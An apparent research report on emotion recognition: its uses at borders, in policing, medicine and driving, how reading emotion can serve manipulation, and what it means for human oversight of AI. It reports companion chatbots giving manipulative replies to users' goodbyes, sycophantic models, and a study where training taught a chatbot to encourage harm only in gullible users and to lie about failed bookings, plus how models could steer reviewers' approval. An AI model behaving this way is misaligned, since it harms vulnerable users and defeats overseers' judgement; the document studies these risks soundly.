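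In an early laboratory test with about 30 volunteers, the deception detector was right roughly three-quarters of the time. If it were right three-quarters of the time for both honest and dishonest travellers at a real border, and one traveller in 100 lied, then out of 10,000 travellers it would flag 75 of the 100 liars and 2,475 of the 9,900 honest people. Only about 3% of the people it flagged would be lying. Real travellers might also be nervous for reasons that didn't apply to the volunteers, such as a past refusal or a tight connection.

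Police use is harder to document. In 2021 a software engineer told the BBC he had installed emotion recognition cameras in police stations in Xinjiang, where Chinese authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs. He said police tested the cameras on Uyghurs and treated the readings as signs of guilt. Someone in custody there could hardly refuse the test or challenge the result.

### Patents and products

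Patents are a poor guide to what companies use because, as the Irish Times points out, companies never commercialise most of them. The newspaper lists patents filed by Microsoft for recording body language and expressions in meetings, by Amazon for tracking emotions in the voice, and by Nvidia for inferring emotions from audio. *Meta patented a wearable that listens all day to guess your feelings* (Toohey, 2026) describes Meta's patent for a device that would record its wearer all day and infer feelings from sounds such as sighs and laughter.

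An executive at WeWork, the office-sharing company, told a reporter that it planned to track moods in its co-working spaces with cameras and listening devices. The company had already built a prototype, which gave high happiness scores to people with uncomfortable smiles, but it never launched a product.

Patents show what their owners think customers might pay for. Andalibi's article summarises an analysis of 86 patent applications for emotion recognition at work and another of 229 vendors selling it for employment. Between them, the applicants and vendors promised fairer hiring, better performance and greater wellbeing, but many of the workers in her studies expected the opposite.

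### Aids for patients and people with autism

The same technology can help the person who uses it. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, lists early detection of autism, assessment of social anxiety, prediction of depression and suicide prevention among the technology's possible medical uses. These uses are plausible, but the evidence that the tools work varies.

Catalin Voss and colleagues at Stanford University (2019) ran a randomised trial of smart glasses as an aid for children with autism. The 71 children were aged six to 12, and all were already receiving behavioural therapy. Forty of them also used the glasses at home, in 20-minute sessions four times a week for six weeks. A camera in the glasses recorded family members' faces, and software told the child which emotion each face seemed to show.

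Children with the glasses gained 4.6 points more than the other children on a standard scale of social skills, which has a standard deviation of 15 points. Three other main measures also improved, but not by enough to rule out chance. The social skills scores came from parents who knew whether their child had the glasses, so their hopes may have influenced the result.

Labels for perceived emotion suit this purpose quite well, since the child is learning how people usually interpret an expression. The child also receives the output and can ignore it. If a school used the same glasses to monitor how family members felt about their child, a mistake could do the relatives much more harm.

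Andalibi warns that patients may lose influence over their care if clinicians trust an emotion recognition tool's reading more than what patients say. For example, a patient who says she feels fine may struggle to convince a doctor whose screen shows "depressed".

### Chatbots that detect distress

Chatbots can scan what people type for signs of distress, without a camera. A person in crisis may write something to a chatbot that they wouldn't tell anyone else.

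In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably. The figures also leave out any cases that OpenAI's methods missed.

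The low base rate makes false alarms hard to avoid. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 90% of users with suicidal intent and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag almost 10,000, so only 12% of its flags would be right. That may be acceptable if a flag leads only to a gentler reply and a helpline number, but much less so if police went to the home of everyone flagged.

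OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, let staff review signs of acute distress in a teenager's linked account and alert a parent. These alerts could save some teenagers' lives, but they may also go to a parent who is the source of the distress.

Detection also has to lead to a suitable response. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In the company's own tests that October, an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower.

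Other models may be much less dependable, since those that Lv and colleagues tested differed widely in how well they judged a crisis. People in distress who turn to a chatbot are unlikely to know how dependable it is.

### Drowsy drivers

Driver monitoring uses much the same equipment as emotion recognition, but drowsiness is a physical state rather than an emotion. InternetUA reports that cameras in some lorries run software from Visage Technologies that checks the driver's face for signs of fatigue or lost concentration. A common measure of drowsiness is the share of time that the driver's eyelids are almost closed.

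Researchers can check a drowsiness detector against brain activity, slow reactions or drifting out of a lane, none of which depends on anyone's opinion of a face. No such check exists for anger or sadness. A false alarm also usually does little harm, causing only a beep or an unnecessary break, unless the employer records the alarms and uses them to discipline drivers.

Emotion recognition and driver monitoring can use the same equipment, which makes it difficult to write rules that restrict the first without restricting the second. *California targets AI emotion recognition in the workplace* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that when California legislators considered banning emotion recognition at work, opponents feared that earlier versions of the bill would also cover safety tools, such as those that detect tired or distracted drivers. After a software update, a camera that measures a driver's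 eyelids could also label emotions, and the driver might not notice.

### Companies that withdrew

HireVue stopped analysing faces because doing so added little to its predictions, whereas Microsoft withdrew emotion recognition from its face service in 2022 because of doubts about the science. The service also stopped estimating gender, age, hair and make-up, among other attributes. Microsoft made an exception for Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind people, because it considered that use beneficial.

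Microsoft didn't leave the field entirely. The Decoder lists Microsoft's Azure among the services that offer sentiment analysis of workplace messages. Some of Microsoft's stated objections to inferring emotion from faces don't apply to classifying a message as positive or negative, though an employee may find either intrusive. MorphCast, by contrast, kept its product and moved its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area after the EU banned most emotion recognition at work.

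General-purpose models have since made the withdrawn capability, recognizing emotions in faces, widely available again. In a 2024 demonstration, ChatGPT inferred from a selfie that the person was in a great mood. The four proprietary models that Wu, Wang and colleagues compared with UEmo-D1 can also label emotions in faces without being specially trained to do so. A developer who once needed Microsoft's face service can now upload a photograph to one of these models and ask how the person seems to feel.

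Model makers can still restrict how customers use this ability. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except where necessary for medical or safety reasons. Enforcing such a rule is harder than removing a feature, because a photograph of someone at a desk looks the same whether a manager or a friend uploads it.

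## How reading emotion can serve manipulation

Reading someone's emotions correctly can make it easier to help or exploit them. A tactful manager who notices that a worker is upset might wait until the worker has calmed down before asking about weekend shifts. A manipulative manager might ask immediately, because someone who is upset may agree just to end the conversation.

Persuasion gives people reasons and leaves them able to weigh them. It can still appeal to emotion, as when a charity's account of a famine makes readers sad. Sadness is an appropriate response to a famine, and it helps readers see why a donation matters. Manipulation exploits a weakness or a temporary state to get people to do what they might refuse if they weighed the reasons properly. Tactful help also adapts to how people feel, but it serves goals they already have.

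Philosophers disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation. On one view, manipulation has to be hidden, as when a shop's chatbot announces "Only 1 left!" while the warehouse is full. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) gives this as an example of persuasion turning into manipulation. But some manipulation happens openly. A companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend or partner, may answer a goodbye with "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) counts such replies as manipulative because they invoke a specific emotion, come just after the user has said they want to leave, and try to override that wish by exploiting emotional vulnerability.

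A rough test is whether the influence would survive an honest explanation. The first manager could tell the worker, "I waited because you were upset." The second could hardly say, "I asked because you were upset." (EU law bans some manipulative techniques, under a narrower definition.)

### The manipulation loop

Software can manipulate people by repeatedly inferring their emotional state, choosing a message to suit it and adjusting to their reaction. Suppose a customer tells a chatbot that she wants to cancel a subscription. The software might infer from the wording and speed of her messages that she is frustrated. It then chooses a message, perhaps an apology, a discount or a warning about what she will lose. If an apology fails, it might try the warning. It can also learn from thousands of customers which message works best for each emotional state.

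A chatbot built to help customers could run the same loop. The difference is whether its makers count it as a success when a customer gets what she came for or when she keeps paying.

The loop can work even if the inferred emotion is wrong or has no name. The software might learn that customers who write short messages late at night tend to accept the second offer. It would then be exploiting tiredness or loneliness without labelling either. The company doesn't need to know what its customers feel, because it can use its records of who cancelled to keep improving its choice of messages. A chatbot trained on users' approval could learn similar tactics without anyone designing them.

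*LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* describes an online shop that used a language model to choose whether messages should stress urgency, value, popularity or novelty, depending on the type of customer and how they had responded before. Clicks rose by 12.5% and the conversion rate by 8.3%, mostly because of customers who had ignored the shop's standard messages. Some of the gain could have come from better writing.

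### What a reading is worth

Knowing a person's state is useful to a persuader only if it changes which message works best. The value of a reading is the difference between two results:

value = Σᵣ P(r) × maxₘ E[effect | m, r] − maxₘ E[effect | m]

Here r is a reading, such as "upset", P(r) is how often the system produces it, m is a message, and E is the expected effect. The first term is the average effect, over all readings, when the persuader picks the best message for each one. The second term is the average effect of sending everyone the single best message.

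Suppose that half of an audience is calm and half is upset, and that a campaign has two messages. The table shows the share of people each message would win over. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| | Calm people | Upset people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 10% | 4% | 7% |
| Message B | 6% | 9% | 7.5% |

Without a reading of people's emotions, the campaign should send everyone message B, which persuades 7.5% of them. With a perfect reading, it would send A to the calm people and B to the upset people and persuade 9.5%.

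Now suppose that the reading is right 70% of the time for both groups. Of the people it labels calm, 70% are calm, so message A wins over 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 4% = 8.2% of them. Of the people it labels upset, message B wins over 0.7 × 9% + 0.3 × 6% = 8.1%. The average is 8.15%, so the reading adds 0.65 percentage points.

A reading that is less than about 56% accurate adds nothing, because message B is then better even for people labelled calm. A campaign that chose messages by tossing a coin would win over only 7.25%, so following an inaccurate reading is worse than having no reading.

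In an audience of ten million, a gain of 0.65 percentage points means 65,000 more people. If each of them is worth $5 to the campaign and each reading costs one cent, the campaign spends $100,000 to earn an extra $325,000. It misreads three million people, but most of these errors cost it little. A weak emotion reader can therefore be profitable at scale even if it is worthless as evidence about an individual, such as an employee facing discipline, because an advertiser only needs to be right slightly more often than the break-even rate.

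Greater accuracy would still make manipulation more effective. In this example, raising accuracy from 70% to 100% would add another 1.35 points, about twice the gain from the weak reader.

The value of a reading also depends on how many people are upset. If only 10% of the audience were upset, sending everyone message A would win over 9.4%. An emotion reader with 70% accuracy would add nothing, because only 21% of the people it labelled upset would really be upset, and A would still be the better message for that group. The reader would need to be right about 88% of the time before it helped, and even a perfect one would add only half a percentage point. Even a perfect reading is worthless if the same message works best in every emotional state.

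### Advertising by mood

The idea of targeting ads by mood caused a scandal in 2017, when *The Australian* obtained an internal Facebook document. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, the document stated that the company could tell from the posts and contacts of young people, some as young as 14, when they felt "worthless", "insecure" or "stressed". It also described how advertisers could reach them when they needed "a confidence boost".

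RNZ's *What's on your mind?* (2017) reports that Facebook denied giving advertisers this information and said the research hadn't followed its usual process. Facebook told Gizmodo that the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves. The document shows that someone at Facebook expected advertisers to be interested in teenagers' moods. It isn't evidence that the company targeted advertisements at those moods or that doing so would have worked.

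In *NationalMood*, Okoshi, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) tested whether mood affects responses to advertising, using records of 100 past advertisements on Yahoo! JAPAN that had about five billion views and three million clicks over 14 days. They estimated users' moods from their web searches. For each day, they paired people who had seen the same advertisement, one who had clicked and one who had not, and recorded which was in the better mood.

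For only six of the 100 advertisements, the same mood went with more clicks on at least 13 of the 14 days. Chance would produce such a pattern in about one advertisement in 500, so mood probably mattered for some of the six. People in a good mood were more likely to click on advertisements with words like "free" and "deals", while people in a bad mood were more likely to click on ones that promised to relieve a complaint.

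The analysis measured how consistent the differences were but not how large they were, and nobody chose advertisements according to mood. Searches may also have revealed more than mood. For example, someone who searches for back pain may get a low mood score and then click on a painkiller advertisement, but an advertiser could have chosen that advertisement from the search alone.

### How much personalisation adds

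Researchers have more often given persuaders facts about a person than readings of the person's emotions. Even the evidence on using facts is limited. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) included only one study that explicitly personalised the messages.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. In three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing the issue with one of 19 language models. Some models received the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some had extra training on data that included age, gender and politics. Personalisation made the models 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no form of it added more than one point. Telling a model to focus on facts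 and evidence added 2.29 points compared with only telling it to be persuasive.

Personalisation can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of written appeals for donations. Messages tailored to the reader's demographic group raised more money than generic ones in only one of them. Messages tailored to the wrong group did worse than generic ones.

Knowing what someone wants may be more useful to a persuader than knowing their age or politics. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a persuader chooses which facts to reveal to get another player to pick a particular one of three policy proposals. In some games, the persuader could see what the other player valued and already knew. When players chose according to their own values, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, succeeded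 in 43% of games without this information and 94% with it. Human persuaders went from 37% to 54%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The figures for o3 come from only 23 and 18 games, and its improvement was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included games they had planned to leave out. But o3 improved even more, from 6% to 65%, against a computer program that responded only to the right facts.

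When o3 couldn't see what the other player knew and valued, it rarely asked. Against people with their own values, it asked what they knew or wanted less than once per game on average, and instead gave them many facts. A sensor might therefore help such a model by supplying information that it doesn't ask for. But Moore and colleagues gave o3 information about values and knowledge, and a reading that someone is upset reveals much less about which argument will work.

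### An experiment with hidden sensors

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the effect of emotion reading itself. Twenty-four people wearing virtual reality headsets each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, an old model by 2026, which argued against their views on subjects such as education and social media. The headsets measured heart rate and pupil size, but the chatbot received the measurements in only two of the four conversations. Participants learned about this halfway through.

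In the first two conversations, while the sensing was still secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position 53% of the time with sensing and 26% without it.

These differences are large, but they may have little to do with reading emotion. Along with the measurements, the chatbot received instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt its reply, and those instructions alone may have changed how it argued. With sensing on, 68% of its replies contained a question, compared with 92% with sensing off, and a more assertive chatbot might be more convincing even without data on the listener's heart rate.

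A preliminary test suggests that the measurements affected the wording. Judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in nearly every reply when the chatbot had both measurements and instructions, but in only 15% when it had the instructions alone. The judges did not rate whether the replies were persuasive, and the researchers did not check whether the chatbot inferred the right emotions during the conversations.

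Researchers could isolate the effect of reading emotion on persuasion by giving the chatbot the same instructions every time but sometimes feeding it another person's heart rate. No published experiment appears to have isolated this effect, by this method or any other, so it is unknown how much more persuasive a chatbot becomes by reading emotion.

Telling people about the sensing may not protect them. Once participants knew, the chatbot's advantage in persuasiveness ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but there was no clear sign that their opinions moved any less. One participant knew about the sensing but couldn't tell what the chatbot was doing with the data. The conversations after the disclosure always came last, though, so tiredness or practice may also have affected the results.

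### Out-persuading experts without sensors

Language models can already persuade better than human experts without physiological data such as pulse. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who argued for positions on British policy in text chats. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could earn cash prizes and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more.

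The models seem to have won mainly by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Across groups of persuaders, those who made more claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

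Being attentive to the other person didn't seem to help much. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. But the persuaders chose their own strategies, and facts may matter more in an argument about policy than in a conversation with someone who is lonely.

AI was also better than professional canvassers at raising money. The researchers gave people a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and AI raised it by about 21p, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic. The model was instructed to explain what donations achieve, but people also rated it as more empathetic than the canvassers. It may have picked up on emotional cues in people's messages, but the experiment cannot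 show whether this contributed to its success.

None of this required a model that is superhuman at reading emotion, in any of the senses described earlier. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinion had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Covert persuasion in everyday use

People in these experiments were paid to have a conversation that a persuader had planned. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 Americans, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group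 used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their views.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure combining three questions, covert persuasion had a small but detectable effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

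One reason is that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added features to encourage discussion of economics. But even among people who did receive the covert arguments, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is less convincing than a sustained argument.

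People in the covert persuasion group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it.

The chatbot did not adapt to users' emotions, so the experiment cannot show how much doing so would have helped. Emotion reading might have identified better moments to bring up basic income, such as when a user was anxious about money, but it could not have made people talk about economics more often. For a company that wants to influence political views, having a reason to raise the subject may matter more than knowing how the user feels.

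### When users say goodbye

Companion apps that aim to keep the user talking don't have this problem, because every conversation has to end. Many users announce that they are leaving. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chatbot logs, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

The researchers had GPT-4o play users who chatted briefly with popular apps and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five companion apps, 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would suffer, or hinted at something the user would miss. A sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, gave no manipulative replies, so companion chatbots don't have to behave this way. The audit shows how often such replies occurred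 in 2025, but not whether the companies designed them or the models picked them up in training.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. In a separate study, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table shows the average results.

| Reply to a goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
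|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer. Hinting at something unsaid made people curious, while the other four tactics made them angry enough to reply. They did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In about three-quarters of the continued conversations that the researchers examined, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many people stayed polite, even when the chatbot had pretended to grab them.

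The apps in the audit responded to an explicit goodbye, so they didn't need to recognise any emotion. An app can manipulate someone's emotions with a fixed sentence, without being able to read those emotions.

Reading emotions would make these tactics more effective only if different people respond best to different messages. On average, the hint kept people talking longest and produced no measurable increase in their intention to quit. If it worked best on everyone, the app would gain nothing from reading a user's emotions. If lonely users responded more to guilt, an app that detected loneliness could use guilt on them and avoid annoying everyone else. De Freitas and colleagues did not test this. Their participants were also talking to the chatbot for the first time, and guilt may be more powerful after months of conversation.

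Manipulation could also be harder to detect when a chatbot adapts to users' emotions. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so outside auditors could look for it by sending the chatbot the same prompts over time. Such audits work less well if the replies also depend on a user's voice or heart rate, since a calm auditor and a distressed user could send the same words and get different answers. Wei and colleagues recommend that systems log which bodily signals the model received, when it received them and what instructions it had for using them. They also recommend letting users turn off the adaptation without losing the service.

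## What emotion reading means for human oversight of AI

People oversee AI by rating a model's answers during training, testing the model before release, approving or rejecting actions it proposes, and stopping it when something goes wrong. These checks depend on people's judgement reflecting the quality of the model's work, without the model steering that judgement. A company might require an employee to approve every payment before an AI agent can make it. That protects the company only if she would refuse a bad payment as readily late on a Friday as on a Monday morning.

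Emotion reading could undermine this assumption. Developers train language models partly on people's approval, and that approval may depend on their mood, confidence and tiredness as well as on the work. A model that could sense these states might therefore learn to get approval for work that doesn't deserve it. It could learn this without intending to, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned approval. If the model also read those states better than people do, the employee's colleagues might not notice that anything was influencing her.

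### Whether approval depends on the reviewer's state

The best-known evidence that tiredness affects judgement comes from a study of Israeli parole boards, which decided in prisoners' favour more often early in the day and after lunch. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites it and another study in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, which found that financial analysts were less accurate when they issued many forecasts in a day.

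But cases that come up late in the day may differ from earlier ones. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, point out that most of the evidence for decision fatigue comes from past records, analysed without a plan registered in advance. They tested for it in medical judgements at a national telephone advice service and found no sign of it.

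Labelling text is closer to the work of rating AI answers. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, and their agreement fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became common. They may have been labelling without paying much attention, but three people are too few to show how common this is.

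There is less evidence on mood. In a small experiment, *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, angry participants were less inclined than others to say they would miss an in-car assistant. Trust has a clearer effect. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that dermatologists who trusted an AI system more were less likely to stick to their own judgement when its advice was wrong, but trust explained only about 6% of the differences in how much they relied on the advice.

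A reviewer's emotional state therefore probably matters, but perhaps not much. Reading it would help a model only if different states called for different answers, just as reading emotions helps an advertiser only if different emotions call for different messages.

### The GPT-4o update

The evidence that people sometimes approve of the wrong behaviour is much stronger. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with people or flatter them when it should correct them. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model that millions of people used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

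In this kind of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't say how much each change contributed, so the ratings may be only part of the cause.

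User approval misled OpenAI again during testing. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. The automated tests also looked good, but none of the ones used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems even when user tests look good.

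GPT-4o didn't need a camera or an accurate reading of anyone's mood for this to happen, because an answer that pleases most people is enough to raise the average rating.

### How much of the problem comes from approval

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that preference training is too simple an explanation for sycophancy, though researchers have often blamed it. In preference training, people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

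Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human preferences in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to grade how far each answer went along with the user. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
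|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The last column is more revealing, because users make many valid points and agreeing with them is often right. Users of Chatbot Arena clearly favoured answers that agreed with invalid claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured answers that didn't. So what a model learns from approval depends on who gives it and what the organisers ask them to judge. Raters also favoured agreement more strongly when the user in the conversation seemed unwilling to hear a different view.

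In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, developers had taught the models to imitate example answers. By the end of that stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

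This doesn't rule out OpenAI's explanation, because the three models are small (three to eight billion parameters) and learned from prepared comparisons instead of live user ratings. But it means that developers who stopped training on human approval would probably still end up with sycophantic models.

The scores call for some caution. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially depending on whether users phrase a view as a question or an assertion. It also warns that most scores come from automated judges, which often haven't been checked against human opinion. Bhattacharjee's group did check its grader, which agreed with people on about 92% of examples.

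People can also partly correct for flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants made decisions, such as how to invest money, with or without a chatbot's advice. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's initial leaning. Its advice still brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, apparently because it also contained useful information.

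Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect, and participants rated that version less useful. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models and found no upward trend in sycophancy. This is fairly good news for oversight, since a reviewer who expects flattery can discount it. But she has to know how much to expect, and the participants didn't fully adjust when the chatbot became more sycophantic than usual.

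### Learning whom to flatter

A model that flatters everyone is easier to catch than one that flatters only the people who reward it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that training can produce a model that flatters selectively. Their work appeared about five months before the GPT-4o update and used language models to simulate users.

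In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users rated sound advice highly, but a minority, whom the researchers had described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rated encouragement highly. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the text and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored no differently from the original model.

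Countermeasures had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm in this setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. In another setting, a chatbot learned to lie about failed travel bookings. When a second model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated ratings to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such feedback but not how often real people give it. The chatbot also relied on descriptions of a user's character instead of readings of their emotions.

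Emotions that users state in text can also affect a model's accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to write in a warmer style and then asked them factual questions. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user also said they were sad, but statements of anger or happiness did not change it significantly.

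The researchers had only trained the models on warmer versions of existing replies, and hadn't rewarded them for giving sad people wrong answers. Three models trained on a colder style did about as well as the originals, so the warmth itself probably caused the errors. A model's accuracy can therefore depend on a user's apparent emotion even if nobody planned it. The problem mostly didn't show up in general tests of knowledge and mathematics.

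Background information can have a similar effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question, 14 models wrongly agreed with the user 7 percentage points more often on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The profiles described invented people, so real profiles may have a larger or smaller effect.

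### Emotion representations inside models

If a model infers how a user feels, developers may be able to see that inference in its internal activity. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such signs in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write stories about characters who felt it, then averaged the model's internal activity over those stories. They subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left a distinctive pattern for each one that they could look for when the model processed other text.

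In conversations, Claude had one set of patterns for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other person's. The researchers also built a tool that highlights emotion patterns word by word in a transcript. A similar display could show developers roughly what a model infers about a user at a given moment.

Such a display would be easy to misread. When a user cheerfully reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose of the painkiller, the pattern for "terrified" grew stronger, reflecting the danger even though the user expressed no fear. Most patterns also concerned only the emotion relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to find lasting emotional states, and it correctly identified which of 15 emotions a speaker was hiding in 76% of test dialogues. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional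 content, so it had probably learned quirks of the invented dialogues.

Developers can adjust these patterns as well as display them. Strengthening the "happy", "loving" or "calm" pattern made Claude more sycophantic, while weakening them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Developers therefore can't get answers that are both honest and considerate just by weakening these patterns. The researchers stress that these results don't show that Claude feels anything.

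Other groups have found similar representations. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that detectors trained on one collection of texts also worked well on others, and that adjusting the representations shifted emotion in several languages. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that simple detectors could use a model's internal activity to distinguish emotions.

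Zhao and colleagues found that raising the activity of the units linked to an emotion by 50% increased Gemma 4's accuracy at recognising that emotion in faces from 60% to 77%, but lowered its accuracy on other emotions by about 5 points. In principle, a developer could weaken emotion recognition in a model that works with human reviewers, but the model might then miss signs of distress in someone who needs help.

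Inspecting a model's internal activity could help auditors determine whether an answer changed because the user seemed sad. They would still have to judge whether the change was wrong, since a considerate reply to a grieving person also depends on recognizing sadness. Auditors without access to this activity can ask a factual question with and without a sentence about sadness and compare the answers, as Ibrahim and colleagues did.

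### Monitoring the people who supervise

Sensing could also support oversight by detecting when a supervisor is too tired or overloaded to judge well. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulates a system that uses annotators' mood and fatigue to help choose whom to ask for a label. The simulation assumes that people perform worse when tired or in a low mood, so it can't show that they do. The telephone advice study is a reason to test that assumption before buying sensors.

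If only a few reviewers were too tired to work well, most flags could be false alarms, as in the earlier example of the angry employees. That might be acceptable if a flag led only to a break or a second opinion.

Flags could do more harm if managers saw them. If a reviewer refused to approve a profitable system, managers might dismiss her objection because she was stressed that day. Reviewers might also hide their tiredness, as monitored workers already hide their feelings, and the readings would then miss the people who most needed a break. A record of when each reviewer is tired would also help a model influence them, so the organisation would have to keep it away from the systems under review.

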